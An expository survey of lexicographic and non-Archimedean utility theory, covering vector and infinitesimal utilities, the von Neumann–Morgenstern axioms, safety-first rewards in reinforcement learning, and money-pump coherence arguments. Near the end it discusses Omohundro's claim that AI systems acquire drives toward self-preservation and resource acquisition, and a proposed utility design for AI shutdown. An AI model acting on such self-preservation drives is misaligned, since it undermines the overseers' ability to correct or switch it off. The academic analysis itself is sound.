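Giarlotta and Campión and colleagues state the classification with three classes. They can omit Souslin chains because every Souslin chain also belongs to one of the other classes. Take a Souslin chain with only countably many jumps. It is not long, because a copy of the countable ordinals would give uncountably many non-overlapping non-empty intervals. It is not planar, because two points on each of uncountably many vertical lines would also give uncountably many such intervals. By the three-class theorem, it therefore contains an Aronszajn chain.

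### Lexicographic vectors

If one real number is not enough, we can give each option several and compare them lexicographically. The lexicographic order on the plane then has the utility U(a, b) = (a, b). This only restates the order, but vectors can also represent preferences over options that are not points. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, describes a team of executives, each with a utility function. The top executive chooses between two options unless she is indifferent, in which case the second in command chooses, and so on. The team's preferences may have no real-valued utility function, but the list of the executives' utilities always represents them.

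Giarlotta measures an order by the shortest series of real-valued functions that represents it lexicographically, where the series may be transfinite.

| Order | Shortest series |
|---|---|
| Infinite sequences of rationals, lexicographic | 1 function |
| Real first coordinate, second 0 or 1 | 2 functions |
| Pairs of options from the order in the previous row, lexicographic | 3 functions |
| n real attributes, lexicographic | n functions |
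| Countable ordinals | Uncountably many |
| Any Aronszajn or Souslin chain | Uncountably many |

A lexicographic order on infinitely many attributes can still have a single utility function. If every attribute takes only rational values, the sequences that are 0 from some place on form a countable order-dense set. When x ≻ y, one such sequence lies between them. It agrees with x through the first place where x and y differ, has a rational smaller than x's next entry in the next place, and is 0 after that.

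In the third row, an option has the form (a, i, b, j), where a and b are real and i and j are 0 or 1. The order needs only three functions because i + arctan(b)/π combines i and b into one number that preserves their lexicographic order. Giarlotta proves that two functions are not enough.

No countable series represents the countable ordinals. A real-valued function on them that never decreases is constant from some point on. Otherwise it would increase uncountably many times, and each increase would need its own rational, but there are only countably many rationals. The first function in the series never decreases, so it is constant from some ordinal on. Beyond that ordinal the second function never decreases, so it too becomes constant, and so on. Because the series is countable, some countable ordinal lies beyond all these points, and the whole series gives the same values to every later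 ordinal.

Utilities that are vectors of real numbers lack several conveniences of real-valued ones. With a smooth utility function for two goods, the ratio of the partial derivatives gives the rate at which the second good makes up for a small loss of the first. A lexicographic agent has no such rate, and a different utility scale can't supply one, because the rate is missing from the agent's preferences themselves.

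Vector utilities are also less unique than real-valued ones. We can replace (a, b) by (f(a), g(b)), where f and g are strictly increasing and g may vary with a. Comparing the second numbers of two options is therefore meaningless when their first attributes differ. A theorem of Giarlotta implies that every pair of functions representing the lexicographic order on the plane has this form, except at countably many values of a.

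Ordinary arguments about maximization need changes too. If the available points form a closed and bounded set in the plane, the agent can still find a best option by maximizing the first coordinate and then maximizing the second among the points that remain. But nearly reaching the maximum first coordinate is no longer almost as good as reaching it, since a point that falls a millionth short is worse than every point that attains it. The best option can also change abruptly. An agent choosing between (0, 1) and (t, 0) picks (t, 0) for every positive t but (0, 1) when t = 0. Finally, a set with upper bounds may have no least upper bound. In the lexicographic plane, every point (1, y) is an upper bound of the points with first coordinate less than 1, and lowering y always gives a smaller upper bound.

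Every order with a real-valued utility function has one that is continuous in the order topology, but Knoblauch shows that an order represented by vectors of real numbers may have no continuous representation. An order that has a representation by vectors of n real numbers has a continuous one, with the order topology on both sides, if and only if every option has a neighborhood on which the order has a real-valued utility function. The lexicographic plane meets this condition because each vertical line is open in its order topology. The lexicographic order on pairs (x, y), where x is real and y is 0 or 1, does not meet it, because every neighborhood of (a, 0) contains both points on uncountably many vertical lines.

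### Transfinite sequences and yes-or-no questions

We can represent the lexicographic plane with the sequences of 0s and 1s from *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach*. We arrange all the points of the plane in a transfinite list and give (a, b) the sequence with a 1 at the place of every point that is no better than (a, b), and a 0 elsewhere. Every non-empty set of places must have an earliest member, since otherwise two sequences could differ without a first difference. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a list exists but gives no rule for producing it. One advantage of these sequences over pairs of real numbers is that every set of them has a least upper bound.

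Mandler shows that far fewer places are enough. Each place in a sequence corresponds to a binary criterion, or yes-or-no question, and the agent prefers the option that gets a "yes" at the first question on which the two options differ. For points (a, b) in the lexicographic plane, the agent first asks "Is a at least qₙ?" for every n, and then "Is b at least qₙ?" for every n, where q₁, q₂, q₃, … is a list of the rationals. If two points have different first coordinates, some question in the first series separates them, and every such question favors the better point. If they have the same first coordinate, only the second series matters.

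An order has a real-valued utility function if and only if some list of questions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, represents it.

- Given a utility function u, the questions "Is u(x) at least qₙ?" represent the order.
- Given a list of questions, let u(x) be the sum of 3⁻ⁿ over all n for which x gets a "yes". If x and y first differ at question n, the option with the "yes" gains 3⁻ⁿ there, and all the later questions together are worth only half as much.

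A lexicographic order with a real first attribute and a second attribute that is 0 or 1 needs an ordinary infinite list of questions followed by exactly one more. The whole plane needs a second infinite list, because any ordinary list leaves uncountably many vertical lines on which all points are tied, and finitely many further questions cannot rank the infinitely many points on a line.

Mandler argues that the number of questions is a better measure of how simple a preference order is than whether it has a utility function. An agent with eight indifference classes needs three questions, because three binary digits can number the classes from 0 to 7, while ranking the classes pair by pair takes 28 comparisons. The lexicographic plane has no utility function and has uncountably many indifference classes, but it needs only countably many questions, so Mandler counts it as concise. The countable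 ordinals need uncountably many questions, as many as they have indifference classes.

An agent who asks the questions one at a time decides between any two options after finitely many questions if the list is an ordinary one. But to compare two points with the same first coordinate, the lexicographic agent would have to finish the first infinite series of questions before starting the second, which Mandler calls infeasible.

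### Infinitesimal utilities

The formula u(a, b) = a + εb represents the lexicographic order on the plane if ε is infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. No positive real ε works. To compare (a, b) with (c, d), suppose first that a > c. Then a − c is a positive real number, while ε(d − b) is smaller than every positive real number, so a + εb > c + εd. If a = c, the utilities differ by ε(b − d), which has the same sign as b − d.

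Rizza constructs such an ε using the compactness theorem of logic, which says that a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets does. The construction starts with all the sentences true of the real numbers, in a language with a name for every real number, and adds the sentence "c is greater than r" for each real number r. Any finite number of these sentences are true of the real numbers if c is large enough, so some ordered number system satisfies all of them. It contains the real numbers and a number c greater than all of them, so ε = 1/c is infinitesimal. Rizza also shows how to obtain most of the results without the axiom of choice.

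The method also works for more than two attributes. For three, the utility can be a + εb + ε²c, since ε² is infinitely small compared with ε. Rizza cites Skala's theorem that every preference order has a utility function with values in some non-standard number system of this kind.

Infinitesimals restore addition and multiplication, so there is formally a rate of exchange, with 1/ε units of the second attribute worth one unit of the first. But 1/ε is greater than every real number, so no amount of the second attribute that the agent could have makes up for losing a unit of the first. The rate is also arbitrary, because a + εb represents the same preferences for every positive infinitesimal ε.

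Least upper bounds are again missing. The infinitesimals are bounded above by every positive real number, but they have no least upper bound. If a least upper bound s were infinitesimal, 2s would be a larger infinitesimal. If s were not infinitesimal, s/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

### Vectors or real numbers

According to the 2024 paper on his approach, Chipman held that utility is by nature a vector with a lexicographic order, and that it is easier to understand this way than as a real number. He preferred sequences even when a real-valued utility exists, and he objected to assuming a countable order-dense subset just to make utility real-valued.

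Decimal notation gives his view some support. We compare two real numbers between 0 and 1 by finding the first digit at which they differ, which is a lexicographic comparison of two infinite sequences. Mandler makes a similar point with binary digits, and calls the difference between a real-valued utility and a sequence of 0s and 1s essentially notational. A real-valued utility is the special case in which an ordinary infinite sequence is long enough, and it is fair to ask why rationality should require sequences of that length.

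*Debreu-like properties of utility representations* (2008) states that using real numbers guarantees a continuous representation, but that many preference structures relevant to utility theory have no real-valued utility. *The Debreu Gap Lemma and some generalizations* (2004) lays the foundations for a theory of continuity for utilities that are not real-valued, so real numbers may not be the only way to get continuity.

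A second reason to keep real numbers is that every complete and transitive ranking has a representation by transfinite sequences, as Chipman showed, so knowing that an agent's preferences have one adds nothing to knowing that they are complete and transitive. Having a real-valued utility function is a further condition, which can be used to prove theorems about equilibrium or optimal choice. This is a reason to assume real-valued utility where the further condition is plausible, but it does not show that an agent who violates the condition is irrational.

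The choice of scale also matters when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent has to average utilities. Real numbers can be averaged, and so can vectors of real numbers, which Melvin Hausner used to extend expected utility to lexicographic preferences. Sequences of 0s and 1s have no natural average, so they can rank options but give no direct way to rank gambles over those options.

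## Lotteries and the axiom that rules out infinite priority

Agents often have to choose without knowing which outcome they will get. Decision theorists model this as a choice between lotteries. A lottery gives finitely many outcomes positive probabilities that add up to 1. Each outcome counts as the lottery that gives it probability 1. If p and q are lotteries and α is a number from 0 to 1, then αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives p with probability α and q otherwise. Only the final probabilities count, so a 1/2 chance of a 1/2 chance of a fig is the same lottery as a 1/4 chance of a fig.

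Suppose an agent prefers two candy bars (A) to one candy bar (B), and prefers one candy bar to death (C).

A preference order on lotteries, like one on any other options, may or may not have a utility function. Having an expected utility function is a stronger condition. It requires a number u(o) for each outcome o such that the agent ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. For example, the agent ranks a lottery with equal chances of A and B by the number halfway between u(A) and u(B).

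### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1947 exactly when an agent has an expected utility function. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use these four axioms, for all lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness and transitivity, which make ≽ a preference order on lotteries.
- Independence: for every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
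- The Archimedean axiom, or Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then some mixture αp + (1 − α)r is exactly as good as q.

**Theorem (von Neumann and Morgenstern).** A relation on lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if it has an expected utility function u. Another function v is an expected utility function for the same preferences if and only if v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives computer-checked proofs of the theorem. A preference that ranks lotteries by their average utility clearly satisfies the axioms. The converse has a short proof if there are finitely many outcomes.

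1. Let b be a best outcome and w a worst one. If they are equally good, so are all lotteries, and any constant function works. Otherwise, let L(s) be the lottery with chance s of b and chance 1 − s of w. If s > t, the only difference between L(s) and L(t) is that, with chance s − t, one gives b where the other gives w. By independence, L(s) ≻ L(t).
2. By the Archimedean axiom, each outcome o is exactly as good as some L(s). By step 1 there is only one such s, and we let u(o) be that number.
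3. In a lottery p, replace each outcome o by L(u(o)). By independence, every replacement leaves the lottery equally good. The result is a lottery between b and w in which the chance of b is the expected utility of p. By step 1, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. ∎

If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one. We can then choose two outcomes, one better than the other, and apply the argument to every finite set that contains both, always giving the worse one utility 0 and the better one utility 1. The uniqueness part of the theorem guarantees that the utilities from different sets agree on the outcomes they share.

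Suppose the agent is indifferent between one candy bar for certain and a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of death and otherwise two candy bars. If we set u(A) = 1 for two bars and u(C) = 0 for death, then u(B) = 0.999999 for one bar. The utility difference between death and one bar is 999,999 times the difference between one bar and two, and this ratio is the same in every expected utility function for these preferences. Such ratios are not meaningful for ordinal utilities, which lack the information about what risks the agent will take.

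The usual argument for independence uses a biased coin. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets r whatever it chose. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, when the agent gets p or q, so the agent should choose the mixture that contains the one it prefers.

Maurice Allais challenged the independence axiom in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 · u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) reports that many theorists no longer regard independence as inviolable, while few worry about violations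 of the Archimedean axiom.

### An agent who accepts no risk of death

Now suppose the agent prefers two candy bars (A) to one (B), and one to death (C), but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. The agent then prefers B to any lottery that gives C with chance c > 0 and A otherwise. Since the agent also prefers A to B, no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, and the agent violates the Archimedean axiom.

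Fishburn's example has the same structure, with winning $2, winning $1 and being executed as the outcomes. In a less dramatic example of his, an agent chooses between $10,000,000 for certain and a bet that a fair coin will land heads at least once before the nth toss. The bet pays $10,000,020 if it wins and nothing if it loses. An agent who prefers the certain sum for every n violates the axiom, even though the chance of losing halves with each additional toss.

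No expected utility function fits the candy preferences. It would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C), and for every c > 0 it would need

(1 − c) · u(A) + c · u(C) < u(B).

This inequality is equivalent to c > t, where t = (u(A) − u(B))/(u(A) − u(C)). Since t is positive, the inequality fails for every c between 0 and t. Making death worse lowers t but never brings it to 0.

Setting u(C) = −∞, where C is death, would not represent the agent's preferences, because every lottery with any chance of death would then have expected utility −∞. The agent would be indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of death, with a candy bar otherwise. But by independence, an agent who prefers a candy bar to death must prefer the lower chance.

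It is doubtful that anyone has such preferences. Defenders of the axiom usually point to tiny risks, such as the additional risk of a fatal accident that a person accepts by walking to a shop for a second candy bar. Fishburn reports that some theorists think our intuitions about extremely small probabilities are too weak to support a principle of rationality, and that many regard the axiom as more of a technical convenience. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe the axiom as "of a somewhat unpleasant existential nature".

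No finite set of choices can refute the axiom, just as none can refute order-density or topological continuity. An agent who refuses a one-in-a-billion risk for the second bar may still have an expected utility function, such as one with u(B) = 1 − 10⁻¹², and accept a risk of one in ten trillion. Money pumps also give it weaker support, since *Money-Pump Arguments* finds them for the other three axioms but only something close to one for this axiom.

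### No utility function of any kind

We have only shown that the candy preferences have no expected utility function. An ordinary utility function could assign numbers to lotteries without averaging over their outcomes. But if the agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, the candy preferences have no ordinary utility function either.

**Theorem.** If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and the agent accepts no risk of death for the second candy bar, then no real-valued utility function represents those preferences.

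Proof.

1. Let c be strictly between 0 and 1. The lotteries A(c) and B(c) both give death with chance c, and otherwise A(c) gives two bars where B(c) gives one. Since A ≻ B, independence gives A(c) ≻ B(c).
2. Let d be strictly between c and 1, and let e = (d − c)/(1 − c), which is between 0 and 1. We can describe A(d) as a lottery with chance c of death and otherwise A(e), because its total chance of death is c + (1 − c)e = d. And B(c) has chance c of death and otherwise gives B. The agent accepts no risk for the second bar, so B ≻ A(e), and independence gives B(c) ≻ A(d).
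3. So A(c) ≻ B(c) ≻ A(d) ≻ B(d) whenever c < d. If v were a utility function, the intervals from v(B(c)) to v(A(c)) would have positive length and would not overlap. There would be one for every number c between 0 and 1, and the proof by disjoint intervals for the lexicographic plane shows that this is impossible. ∎

The agent in effect ranks the lotteries A(c) and B(c) lexicographically, first by the chance of survival, which is a real number, and then by the number of candy bars, which takes only two values. Three outcomes are enough for the theorem because probabilities can take uncountably many values.

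The assumptions also determine how the agent ranks all other lotteries over the three outcomes. It prefers the lottery with the higher chance of survival and, if the chances are equal, the one with the higher chance of two bars. To see why survival comes first, suppose two lotteries have different chances of death, and subtract the smaller chance from both. The rest of the safer lottery has no chance of death, so it is at least as good as B. The rest of the other lottery still has some chance of death, so it is at best A(e) for some e > 0, which is worse than B. Independence then ranks the safer lottery above the other. Under expected utility, by contrast, the ranking of lotteries also depends on where u(B) lies between u(C) and u(A).

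Nothing depends on the outcomes being candy bars and death. Every violation of the Archimedean axiom leads to the same conclusion.

**Theorem.** Suppose a preference order on lotteries satisfies independence. It has a utility function if and only if it satisfies the Archimedean axiom, and in that case it has an expected utility function.

Proof. If the order satisfies the Archimedean axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function on outcomes whose expected value is a utility function on lotteries.

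If the order violates the axiom, there are lotteries p ≻ q ≻ r such that every mixture of p and r is either better or worse than q. By independence, the mixtures improve as the chance of p increases. So there is a number s such that mixtures with a chance of p below s are worse than q, and mixtures with a chance above s are better. Let m be the mixture that gives p with chance s and r with chance 1 − s.

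- If m is better than q, every mixture of m and r with a positive chance of r is worse than q. The previous proof applies, with m, q and r in place of A, B and C.
- If m is worse than q, every mixture of p and m with a positive chance of p is better than q. For each c strictly between 0 and 1, compare chance c of p and otherwise q with chance c of p and otherwise m. By independence, the lottery with q is better. But both are worse than chance d of p and otherwise m, for any d > c. The intervals again do not overlap, and there are uncountably many. ∎

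Independence is essential here. Suppose an agent cares about candy only if death is impossible. A lottery with no chance of death has the value 1 plus the chance of two bars, and a lottery with a chance c > 0 of death has the value −c. This agent still prefers A to B and B to every A(c) with c > 0, but it has a utility function. It violates independence because it prefers A to B but is indifferent between A(c) and B(c) for every c > 0.

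The candy preferences also violate topological continuity. We can treat the lotteries over A, B and C as the points of a triangle with those outcomes as corners. The lotteries A(1/2), A(1/3), A(1/4) and so on are all worse than B, but they converge to A, which is better than B. An agent with an expected utility function has continuous preferences, because a lottery's expected utility changes continuously with its probabilities. With finitely many outcomes, the Archimedean axiom is therefore equivalent to topological continuity for preference orders that satisfy independence, even though the axiom only concerns mixtures of two lotteries at a time.

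### Rational probabilities

If every probability must be a rational number, there are only countably many lotteries over the three outcomes. Every preference order on them therefore has a utility function, including the order of the agent who accepts no risk of death.

The formula for lexicographic orders with a rational first attribute gives a utility function v. The first attribute is the lottery's chance of survival, and its chance of two candy bars replaces g(b). If the list of rationals from 0 to 1 begins 0, 1, then v(A) = 1, v(B) = 3/4 and v(C) = 0.

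These numbers cannot be averaged to rank lotteries. A lottery with a 1% chance of death and a 99% chance of two bars has an average of 0.99, which is higher than v(B), although the agent prefers B. The value v gives that lottery is below 3/4. No other numbers for the outcomes would work either. For any threshold t > 0 there is a positive rational c below it, so the inequality for expected utility fails at a rational probability too. An agent with only rational probabilities can therefore have an ordinal utility function and satisfy independence without having an expected utility function.

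### Expected utility in vectors

Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned the possibility of lexicographic utility. Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in an article in *Decision Processes*, the 1954 volume that also contains Debreu's chapter. He dropped the Archimedean axiom and kept the other three. Suppes considered the article one of the few in the volume with definitive results.

**Theorem (Hausner, for finitely many outcomes).** A relation on lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if we can assign a vector of real numbers to each outcome so that the relation ranks lotteries by comparing their average vectors lexicographically.

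For the agent who accepts no risk of death, we can assign (0, 1) to two candy bars, (0, 0) to one candy bar and (−1, 0) to death.

| Lottery | Average vector |
|---|---|
| Two candy bars | (0, 1) |
| One candy bar | (0, 0) |
| 1% death, otherwise two bars | (−0.01, 0.99) |
| 1% death, otherwise one bar | (−0.01, 0) |
| Death | (−1, 0) |

The first component is minus the chance of death and the second is the chance of two bars. The table lists the lotteries from best to worst.

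Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof. By independence, if shifting probability from some outcomes to others improves one lottery, it improves every lottery wherever the shift is possible. The improving shifts form a convex cone, so adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. The cone does not contain the zero shift, so there is a plane through zero (a line, if there are three outcomes) such that every improving shift lies either on the plane or on the same side of it. This plane gives the first component of the vectors. The same argument, applied to the improving shifts on the plane, gives the second component, and so on until no improving shifts remain.

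With three outcomes, every shift is a point in a two-dimensional space. The candy agent's improving shifts never raise the chance of death, so the first line consists of the shifts that leave that chance unchanged. A shift on this line is an improvement if it raises the chance of two bars.

Each step lowers the dimension by at least one, so n outcomes need at most n − 1 components. Some agents need all n − 1. Suppose we add the loss of a leg as a fourth outcome, and the agent accepts no risk of death to save the leg and no risk to the leg for a second candy bar. Its vectors must then have three components, for the chances of death, of losing the leg and of getting two bars.

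The vectors are less unique than expected utilities. We can multiply any component by a positive number and add a constant to it, but we can also add any multiple of an earlier component. In the candy case, we could assign (−1, 1000) to death instead of (−1, 0). Death would then have a far higher second component than two candy bars, but the ranking would stay the same because the agent uses that component only to compare lotteries with equal chances of death. The agent's preferences determine the ratio between two utility differences only when both pairs of outcomes first differ in the same component.

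Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a more direct derivation, in which the levels come from comparing preference steps. An agent might have to choose between a chance α of getting one candy bar instead of death and a chance 1 − α of getting two bars instead of one. If it always takes the first, however small α is, then the first step is infinitely larger than the second. Taking the first gives one bar for certain, which is lottery B, and taking the second gives death with chance α and otherwise two bars, which is lottery A(α). The agent who accepts no risk therefore always takes the first. Two steps belong to the same class when neither is infinitely larger than the other, and each class becomes a level of the vector.

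Lexicographic vectors can describe some familiar attitudes to money. In an example of Chipman's, reported by Blume and colleagues, one outcome is bankruptcy and the others are positive levels of wealth. The agent minimizes the chance of bankruptcy and, among lotteries with the same chance, maximizes expected wealth. The agent's first priority could also be to maximize its chance of reaching a target level of wealth. Chipman offered this as an explanation of why some people both gamble and buy insurance.

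With infinitely many outcomes, a vector with finitely many components may not be enough to represent the preferences. Hausner's general theorem allows an infinite ordered set of levels, and the value of a lottery is a function on that set. Each function is non-zero only on a well-ordered set of levels, so two lotteries with different values always have a first level at which they differ. Blume and colleagues note that Fishburn used an extra axiom to limit the hierarchy to finitely many levels.

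### Rewards in sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize a reward that they collect step by step. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. This assumes that real numbers are enough. Shakerinava and colleagues ask which rewards are needed if the agent satisfies every axiom except the Archimedean one.

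They use Markov decision processes, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each step produces an event, and an outcome is a finite sequence of events. They add an axiom of memorylessness. For any event e, putting e in front of every sequence either leaves the agent's preferences between lotteries unchanged or makes all lotteries equally good. In the second case, nothing after e matters, so e effectively ends the process.

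Their theorem states that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness if and only if they have a lexicographic utility with some finite number d of components such that

u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ)

for every event e and sequence τ. Here r(e) is a vector of d rewards. The matrix Γ(e) plays the role of a discount factor. It is zero if e ends the process, and otherwise it has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it. Later components of the utility can therefore depend on earlier ones, but not the reverse. The formula follows from the uniqueness of the vectors. If putting e in front of every sequence leaves the preferences unchanged, then u(e followed by τ), as a function of τ, is another utility for the same preferences, so it must come from u by one of the permitted changes.

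The theorem also needs the assumption that finitely many levels are enough, because even a single event gives infinitely many sequences. Suppose the only event is a day of life, so an outcome is a number of days. To compare two lotteries, the agent finds the longest life whose probability differs between them and prefers the lottery that makes it more likely. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. They are also memoryless, because adding a day to every life leaves them unchanged.

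But no vector with finitely many components represents these preferences. For every whole number K, the agent prefers a lottery that gives n + 1 days with probability 1/(K + 1), and n − 1 days otherwise, to n days for certain. Hence u(n + 1) − u(n) is lexicographically greater than K times u(n) − u(n − 1). Since this holds for every K, the first non-zero component of u(n + 1) − u(n) must come earlier than that of u(n) − u(n − 1). So each additional day moves the first non-zero component forward by at least one place, which can happen at most d − 1 times in a vector of d components. The formula for rewards is still correct for preferences that need only finitely many levels.

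The candy case avoids this difficulty. Shakerinava and colleagues introduce the Safety First axiom, which requires an outcome so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If preferences among the lotteries without that outcome satisfy the Archimedean axiom, two components are enough. The unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0) and each safe outcome o gets (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary expected utility function for safe outcomes. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* had already derived a similar representation from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for preferences that are continuous only on part of the set of lotteries.

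In the sequential version, the first component of a lottery's value is minus its chance of disaster, and the second is its chance of safety times the expected total reward given safety. For example, suppose an agent collects a reward of 5 and then faces a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of a further reward of 10. Without discounting, the value is (−0.1, 0.9 · 15) = (−0.1, 13.5). The paper calls the second component the expected utility given safety, which would be 15 here. The difference does not affect any choice, because the agent compares the second components only when the chances of disaster are equal.

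The paper illustrates this with an agent that has four steps to move around a graph, where some states carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting state the agent gives up the highest rewards to take the safer route. From another, where both routes are equally safe, it takes the one with more reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues also show that dropping the Archimedean axiom does not make planning much more complicated. In an ordinary finite Markov decision process with discounting, some fixed rule for choosing an action in each state is best from every starting state. They prove the same for lexicographic rewards, provided every diagonal entry of Γ is less than 1. Under the usual alternative, maximizing reward subject to a limit on expected cost, the best rule may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting state. They trace the difference to the independence axiom,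 which lexicographic agents satisfy and constrained agents violate.

However, their proviso excludes their own model of safety. That model does not discount the chance of disaster, so the corresponding diagonal entry is exactly 1. Discounting it would change the preferences, because the agent would then prefer a later disaster to an earlier one. The proviso is unnecessary when the number of steps is fixed, as in the graph example. We can then find the best action in each state at the last step and work backward, comparing vectors lexicographically at each step.

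*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a two-level lexicographic utility for the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that lets a human supervisor switch it off. The paper argues that a single real-valued utility would be hard to learn from the supervisor's choices, and shows that a two-level utility represents the same preferences. Both kinds of utility can represent the same preferences if the attribute with priority takes only two values, as the table of lexicographic orders showed.

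Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only if the agent should never trade one objective for another, which may be uncommon in practice. An agent that puts safety first would give up any amount of reward to reduce the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.0999999. It considers reward only when its safest options have exactly the same chance of disaster, and such ties may be rare in a complicated environment.

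## What coherence arguments assume

An agent that wants a second candy bar but accepts no risk of death to get it does not maximize expected utility. Coherence arguments are meant to show that any agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes do badly by its own standards, so they seem to rule this agent out.

### The argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, applied this idea to AI. He argued that systems able to improve themselves converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and that they acquire drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later developed the idea in an essay called *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In outline, the argument that Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, takes from these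 two authors is:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss of something it values.
2. Sufficiently sophisticated AI systems are unlikely to be open to such trades, because being exploitable plausibly interferes with acting competently.
3. So sufficiently sophisticated AI systems are likely to act as if they maximize expected utility.

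The lexicographic agent is a test of the first premise. In his 2009 talk *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro describes a utility function as a "real-valued weighting function" over outcomes. He counts a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. No real-valued function represents the lexicographic agent's preferences, so we need to ask whether that agent would ever lose resources in this way.

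### A money pump against a cycle

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the salary is much higher, and pays the dean $20 to switch. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious and the salary is only slightly lower, and pays another $20. For the same reason, the candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one and pays a third $20, ending up with the original contract after paying $60 in total.

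This version works only on someone who does not look ahead. A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can foresee that accepting the associate contract would lead to paying for the full one. The candidate prefers the assistant contract to that result and so stops after the first trade.

Gustafsson therefore uses a series of offers that also works on agents who plan ahead. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean announces three offers, of which the candidate can accept at most one:

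1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no further offers.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate one.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant one.

The candidate would accept the third offer, since it prefers the assistant contract to the full one. The second offer is therefore really a choice between the associate and assistant contracts, and the candidate would take the associate one. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. The candidate pays the $20, although it could have kept the full professorship for free by declining all three offers.

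One rule that produces this cycle is close to a lexicographic order. It compares salaries first, ignoring differences of about $500, and then compares prestige. The cycle comes from ignoring these small differences. A lexicographic agent never ignores a difference in salary, so it ranks the assistant contract first, the associate one second and the full one third.

### Why a lexicographic agent escapes

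No finite money pump, even one that involves lotteries, can exploit the lexicographic agent if its preferences satisfy independence. To prove this, we need a general description of the situations in which someone might try to exploit the agent.

A decision tree has choice points, where the agent picks a branch, and chance points, where each branch has a known probability. A plan fixes what the agent does at every choice point, so it determines a lottery over the outcomes at the ends of the branches. To plan backwards, the agent first picks a best branch at each of the last choice points. It then moves back one point at a time, taking its later choices as given.

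**Theorem.** Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Then in a finite decision tree, planning backwards gives a plan whose lottery is at least as good as that of every other plan.

Proof. We use induction on the number of points in the tree. If there are no points, there is only one lottery. Otherwise, the i-th branch from the first point leads to a smaller tree, where planning backwards gives some lottery pᵢ. By the induction hypothesis, pᵢ is at least as good as the lottery qᵢ that any other plan gives there.

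- If the first point is a choice point, the agent picks a branch whose lottery p is at least as good as every pᵢ. Such a branch exists because there are finitely many and the preferences are complete and transitive. Any other plan picks some branch i and gets qᵢ. Since p ≽ pᵢ ≽ qᵢ, transitivity gives p ≽ qᵢ.
- If the first point is a chance point, planning backwards gives a mixture of the lotteries pᵢ, and any other plan gives a mixture of the lotteries qᵢ with the same probabilities. Replace each pᵢ by qᵢ, one branch at a time. By independence, no replacement improves the mixture, so by transitivity the first mixture is at least as good as the last. ∎

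In a money pump, the agent can keep some lottery X by declining every offer, and the exploiter tries to leave it with X⁻, which is X minus a payment. The agent's plan leads to a lottery at least as good as X, and X is better than X⁻, so the plan never leads to X⁻.

The proof compares lotteries without assigning them numbers, so it does not use the Archimedean axiom. The agent who accepts no risk of death for a second candy bar can satisfy all three of the theorem's assumptions. If it does, it never pays for something it could have kept for free, but it still does not maximize expected utility. The first premise of the coherence argument is therefore false, even for agents that satisfy every axiom except the Archimedean one.

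A footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of such a rule, Gustafsson's Stochastic Leximin. It compares two lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome and prefers the smaller chance. If these are equal, it compares the chances of the second-worst outcome, and so on. (The printed definition has "greater" where it needs "smaller", so it would rank a sure bad outcome above a sure good one.) Gustafsson notes that the rule satisfies the other three axioms and that no money pump can lead an agent who follows it to a sure loss. When the only outcomes are two bars, one bar and death, the rule gives exactly the preferences of the agent who accepts no risk.

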